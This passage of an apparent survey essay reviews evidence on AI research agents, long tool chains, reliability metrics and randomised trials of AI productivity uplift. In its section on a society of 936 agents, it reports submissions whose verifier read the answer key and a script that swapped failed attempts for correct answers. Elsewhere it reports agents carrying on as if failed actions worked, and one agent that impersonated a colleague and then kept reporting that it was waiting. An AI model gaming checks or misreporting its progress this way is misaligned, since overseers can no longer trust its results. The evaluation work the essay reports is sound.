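Blind peer review, as at the workshop, hides failed attempts, and busy reviewers may know little about the exact question. Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was finished but not yet public, then asked the paper's own authors to review the result. The agent could not find the answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

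They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives a different kind of data from what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, graphics processors and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

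Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with hypotheses much like those of the human authors, then dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six ways of using the model's internal signals and concluded that no such signal could help, a conclusion its reviewer called a "huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, so a lack of money does not explain the result.

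The agents also made poor use of good criticism. They asked AI reviewers for comments throughout, and these comments included many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a gap between the ability to recognise weak research and to produce strong research. They add that they cannot be sure the AI reviewers could recognise weak research, because a reviewer that rejects every paper would have given the same verdicts.

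Two papers are a small sample, and the human authors knew that an AI had written what they were scoring and may have preferred their own approach. Still, bias alone does not easily explain low scores that two confident experts supported with detailed reasons. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold had nearly all the same problems, so they are unlikely to be specific to one model or scaffold.

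### Recovering findings that the agents had not seen

Du and Chung (2026) report a more favourable result in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They took three papers that ICLR had selected for talks, split the main findings of each into 10 to 12 parts, and gave agents only the question and the experimental set-up, with no web access. The score is the share of parts that the agents found themselves and supported with evidence.

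Du and Chung's system, Station, runs six agents on three companies' models. The agents choose their own directions and read each other's papers. Du and Chung added two features to stop the agents from giving up early. A supervising agent holds each of the others to its research plan for a minimum period, and at regular intervals every agent has to consider whether human researchers would find its work worthwhile. The table gives the share of findings recovered. The range for The AI Scientist's second version covers three language models from 2026.

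| Subject of the withheld paper | Station | OpenAI's Codex with several agents | The AI Scientist, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a game-playing program plans ahead | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Hidden regularities in language-model output | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How neural networks keep track of time | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The three papers were already public, so they may have been in the models' training data. But this cannot explain Station's lead, because the rival systems used models from the same set and recovered far less. In two other tasks, which had no withheld paper, some of Station's findings matched results that human researchers published after the models' training cutoff, so leakage is a less likely explanation for those matches.

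The cause of the lead is less clear. Without the supervisor and the periodic reflection, Station's score on the first task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, but the reduced system still recovered three times as much as the best rival. Most of the advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the mixture of models, the agents' freedom to disagree or the amount of text they generated. Du and Chung gave all the systems equal experiment time, which does not guarantee an equal number of tokens.

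The low scores of The AI Scientist's second version are also relevant to the scaling claim. It ran on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8, all far newer than the models in the *Nature* article, and recovered about a fifth of the findings at most. Nobody ran it on this test with older models, so the newer ones may well have raised its scores. But better models alone did not make it good at this kind of research, and similar models in another scaffold did much better.

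Station's success can be reconciled with the two rejections because Du and Chung counted findings, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked whether a whole paper deserved publication. Station was best at detecting patterns and worst at explaining them, for instance at showing how the game-playing program builds its plans. Du and Chung also report that the agents spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers would find uninteresting. Their partial remedy, forcing agents to persist, addresses the same tendency to give up early that spoiled the two papers. However, recovery is a narrow standard, because agents get no credit for valuable findings that the human authors missed.

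### A society of 936 agents

The largest test so far is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors released on 19 November 2026, according to *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026). Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, shared them on a common server and reviewed each other's work. People provided the equipment, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Maier (2026) describes the results in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

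The agents were good at checking numbers and code. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. When agents recomputed main findings from the saved data, every claim they tested held up. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents were not simply confirming what they had set out to show.

One episode shows the value of reading code. The agents founded a journal, and its agent editor found serious faults in the code of three submissions. In one, the program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, a different agent checked its own submission, found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the study. Without the leak, accuracy fell from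 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Agents that read only the text of a paper were much less useful. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, apparently because those versions disclosed the problem. Another agent turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The reviewers' labels were therefore somewhat informative, but nobody could have told which criticisms would overturn a conclusion without running the programs.

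The agents often misinterpreted their results. Among 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. This is the confusion between "no significant gain" and "negligible gain" from the invented example at the start. One group of agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as evidence that self-improvement had collapsed.

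Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that AI agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. In the study it covers, two Gemini models compared 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months and rated the agents about two points higher out of ten for rigour. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. Both models read only text, and the study found that 21 AI judges of this kind failed a simple check involving text with scrambled words.

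The second half is based on a comparison of 125 agent studies with 166 human papers, all on continual learning, or how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones.

| Share of papers | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a solution that beat the best existing one | 11% | 76% |

These differences are very large, but the two groups were selected differently. The human papers had all been accepted by leading conferences, where reviewers expect a new method, while the agent studies include whatever the agents produced. Selective reporting here favors the humans rather than the agents, because only the human successes are included. When the agent studies were compared with ordinary preprints, most of which had passed no such filter when posted, the gap in novelty was only 0.39 points out of ten.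 The agents probably do produce fewer new methods, since most of their studies diagnosed a problem without trying to solve it, but comparing 20% with 90% exaggerates the difference between typical agent and typical human work.

### Which early criticisms still apply

Leading agents of 2026 can run long series of experiments, so the objection that their experiments crash is out of date. None of Fujimura's five runs or the two runs with Opus 4.8 ended in broken code. Agents also no longer need a human-written template.

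Invented numbers have also become less of a problem, at least in systems that keep complete records. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the reported figures in all five of Fujimura's first drafts. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented results and found no evidence of any. The remaining errors are in the conclusions agents draw from correct numbers. In one of Fujimura's runs, random substitutes for the satellite data produced changes as large as the real data did, yet the first draft presented the change seen with the real data as a finding. The agent corrected this only after a reviewer with access to the records pointed it out.

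Agents still have a weak knowledge of the literature, though the problem is milder than it was. Beel and colleagues found a median of five references per manuscript, while the two agents in the shadow evaluations cited 16 and 36 papers. The human authors cited 52 and 69. Agents also tend to have the same ideas. Fujimura's five agents could not see one another's work, but all of them considered the same satellite dataset and four built their studies on it. Checking each idea separately against past papers would not detect this repetition.

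Automated reviews remain a poor basis for claims about quality. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) presents a fully autonomous system from Google whose papers receive higher average ratings from AI reviewers than human conference papers do. The system revises its papers through simulated peer review, so it may have learned to write what such reviewers rate highly. The paper's other main claim, that the system's methods outperform the best human ones in experiments, is more informative because other researchers can rerun the code.

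The criticism of research judgement is the best supported by current evidence, but it may soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues tested models from the middle of 2026 and plan to repeat the experiment with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers.

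## Long tool chains and how errors build up

Selective reporting is one reason an agent can do well in a demonstration and badly in ordinary use. Another is the length of the work, because an agent that runs for hours may take hundreds of actions, each of which can go wrong. A third is that users bring tasks nobody has rehearsed.

### Devin in demonstrations and in use

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, presented as a fully autonomous software engineer. A video showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork without help. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report that their company, Answer.AI, gave it 20 tasks. Devin succeeded on the first two, one of which was to copy data from a Notion database into Google Sheets. Of the other 18, it completed one and failed 14, and the results of the remaining three were inconclusive.

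The team could not predict which tasks would work, and some that failed closely resembled the early successes. They once asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service. Railway does not allow this, but Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that did not exist.

Three successes in 20 tasks is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 36%. That is close to the 13.86% of SWE-bench problems that Cognition reported Devin had resolved. The two sets of tasks differ, so the match is partly luck, but the published score was a much better guide to ordinary use than the video.

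Coding agents have improved a lot since then. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested whether agents could rerun the code of published papers with only the code, the data and a short description file. The best agent completed all 39 tasks and several others missed only one, even after the team had corrected faulty tasks and closed shortcuts. The scaffold still mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4 scored 95% in OpenAI's Codex but 51% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%.

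### How small error rates multiply

Suppose a chain has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, and one failure ruins the result. Then:

P(chain succeeds) = *p*^*n*

With 20 steps at 95% each, this gives 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

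An agent in the top row will usually complete a five-step demonstration but almost never finish a 100-step job, so a genuine demonstration can still mislead people about how the agent will do on long jobs.

Now add a check after each step that catches and repairs four errors in five. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. In general, if *e* is the error rate per step and *r* is the share of errors that the check repairs:

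P(chain succeeds) = [1 − *e*(1 − *r*)]^*n*

Longer chains need better checks. The check would have to repair 49 of every 50 errors to keep the 82% over 200 steps. The formula also assumes the check never damages a good step, which is optimistic.

The simple model is most useful as a baseline. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes single software repairs 80% of the time. Under the model, it should complete four in a row 41% of the time. A score near 41% would therefore be no evidence that long tasks pose a special difficulty, but a score of 10% would need an explanation beyond the model.

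### What the simple model leaves out

Errors are often correlated. If an agent misunderstands one task in 20 and gets every step of it wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and so does a chain of 20 steps. With independent errors, the chain would succeed only 36% of the time. Correlation can also hurt. *Benchmarking the Residual* cites an experiment in which models answered more accurately when their earlier outputs contained fewer errors, so an agent that has already made a mistake may be less able to recover from it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and finds that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

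Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a derailed run in a simulated software company in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two derailed the run. A model that treats all steps as equal fits this run poorly, because most of the steps did not matter.

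Failure can also make a run longer. An agent that keeps retrying can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a comparison of long and short runs may exaggerate the harm that length does.

The largest omission is recovery from errors. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error. The sample contains no successful runs, so these figures don't measure how often checks work.

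Researchers have tried to measure how errors compound by looking at how success rates fall as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need to do it. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 80% becomes 64%. In 2026, Ord concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that data from different tasks cannot show whether it does.

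An agent's average failure rate per step can fall over a run even if its failure rate on each task stays the same. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of steps on half its tasks and at 10% of steps on the other half. Its average failure rate at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, so the average has fallen to about 2.2%. Running the same tasks repeatedly can separate this effect from a real change in the failure rate on each task.

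### VirBench and a dedicated retrieval tool

Downloading viral sequences takes a chain of steps that agents handle badly alone but well with the right tool. Virologists often begin a study by downloading these sequences from NCBI Virus, a large public database. VirBench tests whether agents can do this, using 120 queries about 40 pathogens and hand-verified answers. Laura Luebbert, one of its developers, described the results in a 2026 essay published by Anthropic, which did not lead the work. According to the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Nasri Ferdous solves a globally known problem in bioinformatics*, Ferdous Nasri, a doctoral researcher at the institute, initiated the collaboration, and Anthropic and OpenAI supplied tokens for running the models.

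One query was for Ebola sequences from human patients in Africa, collected between January and 20 June 2014, above a minimum length and with few unreadable bases. An expert can set these filters in the website's menus. Much of the filtering works only on the website, so an agent has to combine several programming interfaces, fetch the results page by page and apply the remaining filters itself. Agents returned too few sequences when they stopped partway and too many when they applied a filter wrongly. They did worse on queries with more than three or four filters, as expected if each filter adds another chance of error.

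The six systems tested had mean accuracies from 16.9% to 91.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 sequences when given the same Ebola query three times. The correct number was 266.

The team then used each set to estimate when the outbreak began. The full set gave January 2014, in line with earlier research. One of the two smallest sets gave 1922, which any virologist would reject. The set of 106, which contained no sequences from Guinea, gave April 2014, which looks reasonable but is wrong. This error is more dangerous because nothing later in the analysis would reveal it.

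Luebbert's team then worked with researchers at NCBI, which runs the database, to build gget virus. This program carries out the whole retrieval in a fixed way and logs what it did. With it, every agent scored above 90%, GPT-5.5 reached 99.7%, and most of the variation between runs disappeared.

| | Without gget virus | With gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean accuracy | 16.9% | above 90% |
| Highest mean accuracy | 91.3% | 99.7% |

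The weakest agent with the tool did about as well as the strongest without it. For this job, a reliable tool mattered more than a better model. The tool replaces a fragile series of steps with a single call, which makes the chain shorter and more reliable. The difference grows with the number of retrievals a study needs. If we treat accuracy as the chance that one retrieval is right, ten in a row would all succeed 40% of the time at 91.3% accuracy and 97% of the time at 99.7%.

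The result depends on the tool's quality, since wrong predictions from tools caused nearly all of ChemToolAgent's errors on specialised tasks. VirBench is also a favourable test for gget virus, because the same team built both and designed the tool to reproduce what the website does. Luebbert adds that better models may soon not need the tool, though a fixed program would probably still be cheaper and easier to audit.

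### Measuring repeated success

The usual test score is the average success rate on one attempt, often called pass@1. When an agent makes *k* attempts at each task, pass@*k* is the share of tasks it solves at least once, and pass^*k* is the share it solves every time. τ-bench introduced pass^*k* in 2024. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that on τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt and solved 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts.

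Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to newer models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their benchmark has 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. After each attempt, a program checks the company's database and fails the agent if any change is missing, wrong or extra. Each model tried each task 20 times.

| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts |
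|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi-K3 trails Opus 5 by 9 points when success means solving a task on one attempt, and by 30 points when it means solving the task on all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so its developer could have recorded a successful demonstration of any of those.

Opus 5's failures were also spread unevenly across tasks. It solved nearly half of the tasks all 20 times and succeeded in about 36% of its attempts at the rest. If every task were equally hard for it, it would have solved almost none of them 20 times in a row, since 0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%. A user who knew which group a task belonged to could depend on the agent fairly well for tasks in the first group.

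The number of steps explains little of the failure rate. Insurance tasks needed fewer actions on average than booking tasks (4.7 versus 8.8), yet the models averaged lower scores on them (33% versus 40%). Most failures began when a tool returned an error or a search found nothing, and the agent did not recover. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked.

Not every test shows such a gap. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks on a computer desktop five times each. It earned full credit on 42 in every run and on six in none, so only two tasks had mixed results. Consistency seems to drop mainly on tasks near the limit of what the agent can do. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics Research* reports a similar pattern in biology. The best models solved ordinary problems in all five attempts or in none, but when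 they solved one of the hardest problems, it was often in only one or two of the five attempts.

AI models show some inconsistency even on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated runs and all the variants. Each question takes a single reply and no tools, so the exam measures models rather than tool chains. It probably also overstates inconsistency on everyday questions, because each group started from a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

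It is less clear whether agents are becoming more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months, running each one five times per task. Accuracy rose much more than their overall reliability score, which combines consistency, resistance to disturbances and how well a model predicts its own success. The models coped well when the testers made tools fail, but many did worse when the testers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

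Nadgir and colleagues found the opposite when they compared five coding agents. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. The two findings are compatible because an agent that solves nearly every task has results that can't vary much between runs, while one that solves half of them may solve the same half each time or a different half.

### Why some long runs recovered

The strongest claim about compounding error is that it prevents agents from doing long work at all, and early in 2026 there was good evidence for this. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent attempted multi-part research projects and beat the existing method in only one of 15 runs. It could usually start the work but completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

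Later runs contradict the claim in that form. Fujimura's five research runs and the two by Kirgis and colleagues all produced complete papers. Anthropic's search for new enzymes took 949 agent sessions. If every session had needed to succeed, the search would have had less than one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, even with a 99% success rate per session.

That search withstood errors because much of it involved examining candidates separately, so a failed session might miss an enzyme but would not spoil the other sessions. The research runs were more like true chains, but the agents could recover because software errors tend to be visible and easy to fix. A crashed program produces an error message, and the agent can edit the code and run it again. Luebbert gives the same reason for the rapid progress of coding agents, whose work other software can test within minutes. Machine-checked mathematics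 guards against errors most strictly, because the proof checker rejects a faulty step before the final proof can rely on it.

Other errors give no such signal. An incomplete list of 106 Ebola sequences looks just like a complete one, and no program crashed when Kirgis and colleagues' agents abandoned promising hypotheses too early.

Saving the agent's work at intervals helps only with some errors. Wang and colleagues judged that returning to an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault was in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again. Returning to a saved state also can't undo a payment or message already sent.

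Compounding error therefore limits agents mainly where mistakes are hard to see or impossible to reverse. The number of steps alone is a poor guide to whether a run will succeed. A person who reviews each change can also catch mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues credit such review with making coding assistants popular before they were reliable.

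## Trials of people working with and without AI tools

The popularity of coding assistants doesn't show that they save their users time. Tests of agents don't show it either, because they measure what a system achieves by itself, and a very capable system can still do little to improve the work of people who use it.

### Why a capable system may add little

People may already have a good alternative to the AI tool. A programmer who has maintained a piece of software for years often knows which lines to change, and a student with internet access can find videos of most laboratory techniques. People may also use the tool badly, for example by accepting wrong answers or ignoring a feature that would have helped.

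The system may also speed up only one step of the work. Suppose that step takes a share *s* of the total time, the system makes it *k* times as fast, and using the system costs extra time *c* for writing requests, waiting and checking. As a share of the original time:

New time = 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* + *c*

If writing code takes 30% of a job and AI makes it three times as fast, the job takes 80% of the original time when there is no extra work (*c* = 0). If the extra work adds 25% of the original time, the total is 105%, so the user is slower overall even though the code is written three times as fast.

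Some of the extra work can fall on colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but the gains were only partly reflected in the firms' output. With agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial.

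### What random assignment adds to self-report

Surveys are easier to run than trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some minor jobs quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it.

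To answer either question, people have to imagine a month of work without AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff, who knew that people's beliefs had differed from measurements before, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random.

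A randomised trial compares actual work done with and without AI, rather than relying on an imagined comparison. Researchers randomly assign who has access to AI, or which tasks a person may use it for, so the two groups differ on average only in access.

### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of 16 developers working with and without AI tools. The developers had an average of five years' experience on the open-source projects they worked on, which averaged more than a million lines of code.

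Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether AI was allowed for that job. When it was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported their hours. Because they defined the jobs before the toss, AI could not inflate the result by making code longer or splitting the work into smaller pieces. Some earlier studies were open to this problem because they counted lines of code or the number of changes.

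The developers completed 246 jobs and took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists forecast a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The raw averages showed a 34% increase, but the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

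Developers were allowed to use AI but didn't have to, so those who could tell when it would waste their time would have lost nothing. The slowdown suggests that they misjudged when to use it, or accepted slower work because it felt easier. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that developers were too optimistic about AI, but mixed evidence that they chose it to make the work easier. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also lost more time on the jobs they knew best, which may be because they could already do those well without AI. These explanations are tentative because 16 developers are too few for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

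The result does not contradict earlier trials in which AI saved a lot of time. In one trial that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers with AI wrote a simple web server 56% faster. They had no existing code to understand, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs.

### The follow-up and the newest estimate

The 19% slowdown applies to tools from the first half of 2025 and is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. A negative number in the table means AI saved time.

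| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. If the two estimates are independent, the change from +19% to −18% is still larger than chance would usually produce, but the six developers who did not return may have differed from the ten who did.

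METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. For example, if AI would halve the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and make no difference to the other six, it would save 20% overall. If the developer withholds two of the four, the trial will measure a saving of only 12.5%. The coin toss still gives a fair comparison for the submitted tasks, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work.

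Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks where AI was not allowed, and one finished none of them. Developers who did other work while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the trial probably understates the real time saving. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, raises the estimated speedup from about 6% to 20%, but only with assumptions its author chose to favour a high figure.

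METR's newest estimate comes from a pilot in which everyone worked with AI, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, participants could not hold back the tasks that would benefit most from AI. But the pilot compared two AI models, so its figure cannot replace the 19%, which came from comparing work with and without AI.

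METR has also estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). That estimate does not come from a trial, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI probably speeds up experienced developers now, but these studies do not reliably show by how much.

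### Novices in a biology laboratory

Experienced developers may gain little from AI tools because they already know so much. Novices have more to gain, and one concern is that AI could give them dangerous laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

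Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants attempted five tasks in a real laboratory without instruction. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

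The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is not significant, but the trial does not show that it is negligible. The results are compatible with a doubling of the completion rate or a fall of three-quarters, though they are good evidence against an increase of more than 2.6 times.

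The trial had little power because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without and 27% with. In both cases the models would slightly more than double the rate, and the interval does not exclude an effect of that size. But the result contradicts the predicted level of success, since four completions out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of only about 2% to 13%.

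The secondary outcomes are more favourable to the models:

- **Growing cells:** 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without (*P* = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner.
- **All five tasks combined:** a statistical model estimated that language models raise success on a typical task 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.
- **Partial progress:** a larger share of people with language models completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

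Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success at growing cells was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons. The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing the low completion rates. The 21 steps are also weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Together, these results suggest a modest benefit, especially in getting started.

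The participants' behaviour helps explain why the benefit was not larger. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better. In the group with language models, 40% never uploaded an image. On one task, people with models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Over the trial, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

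Stronger models, or users with more practice, might produce a larger effect. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Written answers and laboratory work

Other studies measure how much AI helps novices with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer-based tasks. The questions came from tests that developers also use to evaluate models, including Humanity's Last Exam.

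A novice can do well on written questions by copying the model's answers. If novices copied every answer, their uplift would equal the model's score minus the score they would have got alone, and the study would be measuring the model. In a laboratory, a novice given a correct answer still has to recognise it as correct, find the right materials and carry out the procedure by hand, often over several days. A large uplift on written questions and a small one in the laboratory can therefore both be accurate.

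Experts also write test questions in precise technical language, while a novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference in expertise may explain why their result differs from demonstrations in which trained researchers worked successfully with other AI systems.

### The withdrawn study of materials scientists

The most optimistic of the well-known results on trained researchers came from Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In November 2024 Toner-Rodgers posted a paper about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and generated 17% more product innovations.

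Many readers wanted figures like these, which appeared to measure AI's effect on real discoveries in a working company. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, The Economist and The Wall Street Journal cited the paper, two leading MIT economists praised it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congress's research service referred to it. Toner-Rodgers had submitted it to a leading economics journal, but it had not yet passed peer review.

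On 16 May 2025, MIT disavowed the paper after a confidential review. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the university states that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two economists thanked in the paper, said that they had taken their concerns to MIT and that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT asked the preprint server arXiv to withdraw the paper because Toner-Rodgers, who had left the university, had not done so. According to an editor's note from The Atlantic, arXiv removed it, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements. Student privacy law kept MIT from publishing the details of its review, so its statement does not explain what was wrong with the data.

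The retained share is undefined because MIT's review provided no sound data on researchers with and without the tool. A finding of zero effect would need such data, so replacing 44% with zero would be a mistake. Someone who expected a 10% gain before reading the paper should go back to expecting 10%.

Surveys don't fill this gap in the evidence. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, reports that scientists believe AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. That figure is self-reported, like the developers' belief that AI had saved them 20% of their time. The scientists also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which suggests that testing is now delaying some of their work.

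### Uplift and tool gain

These trials cannot show how much tools add to a model. In METR's first trial, Cursor combined a model with tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. The 19% slowdown is the effect of access to the whole package, so the tools could have greatly improved the model's work even though the package slowed these developers down.

Separating the effect of the model from the effect of its tools would take three groups: people without AI, people with a model that has no tools, and people with the same model and its tools. Comparing the last two groups would show how much the tools add when a person is involved. The tools could add less than they do when the model works alone, because people can do some of the tools' work. For example, a chemist who knows how to run a simulator can paste its output into a chatbot. The tools could also add more, if they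 save the person from copying files back and forth or let the model test its code before anyone reviews it.

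## How often first reports were too high, and which claims held up

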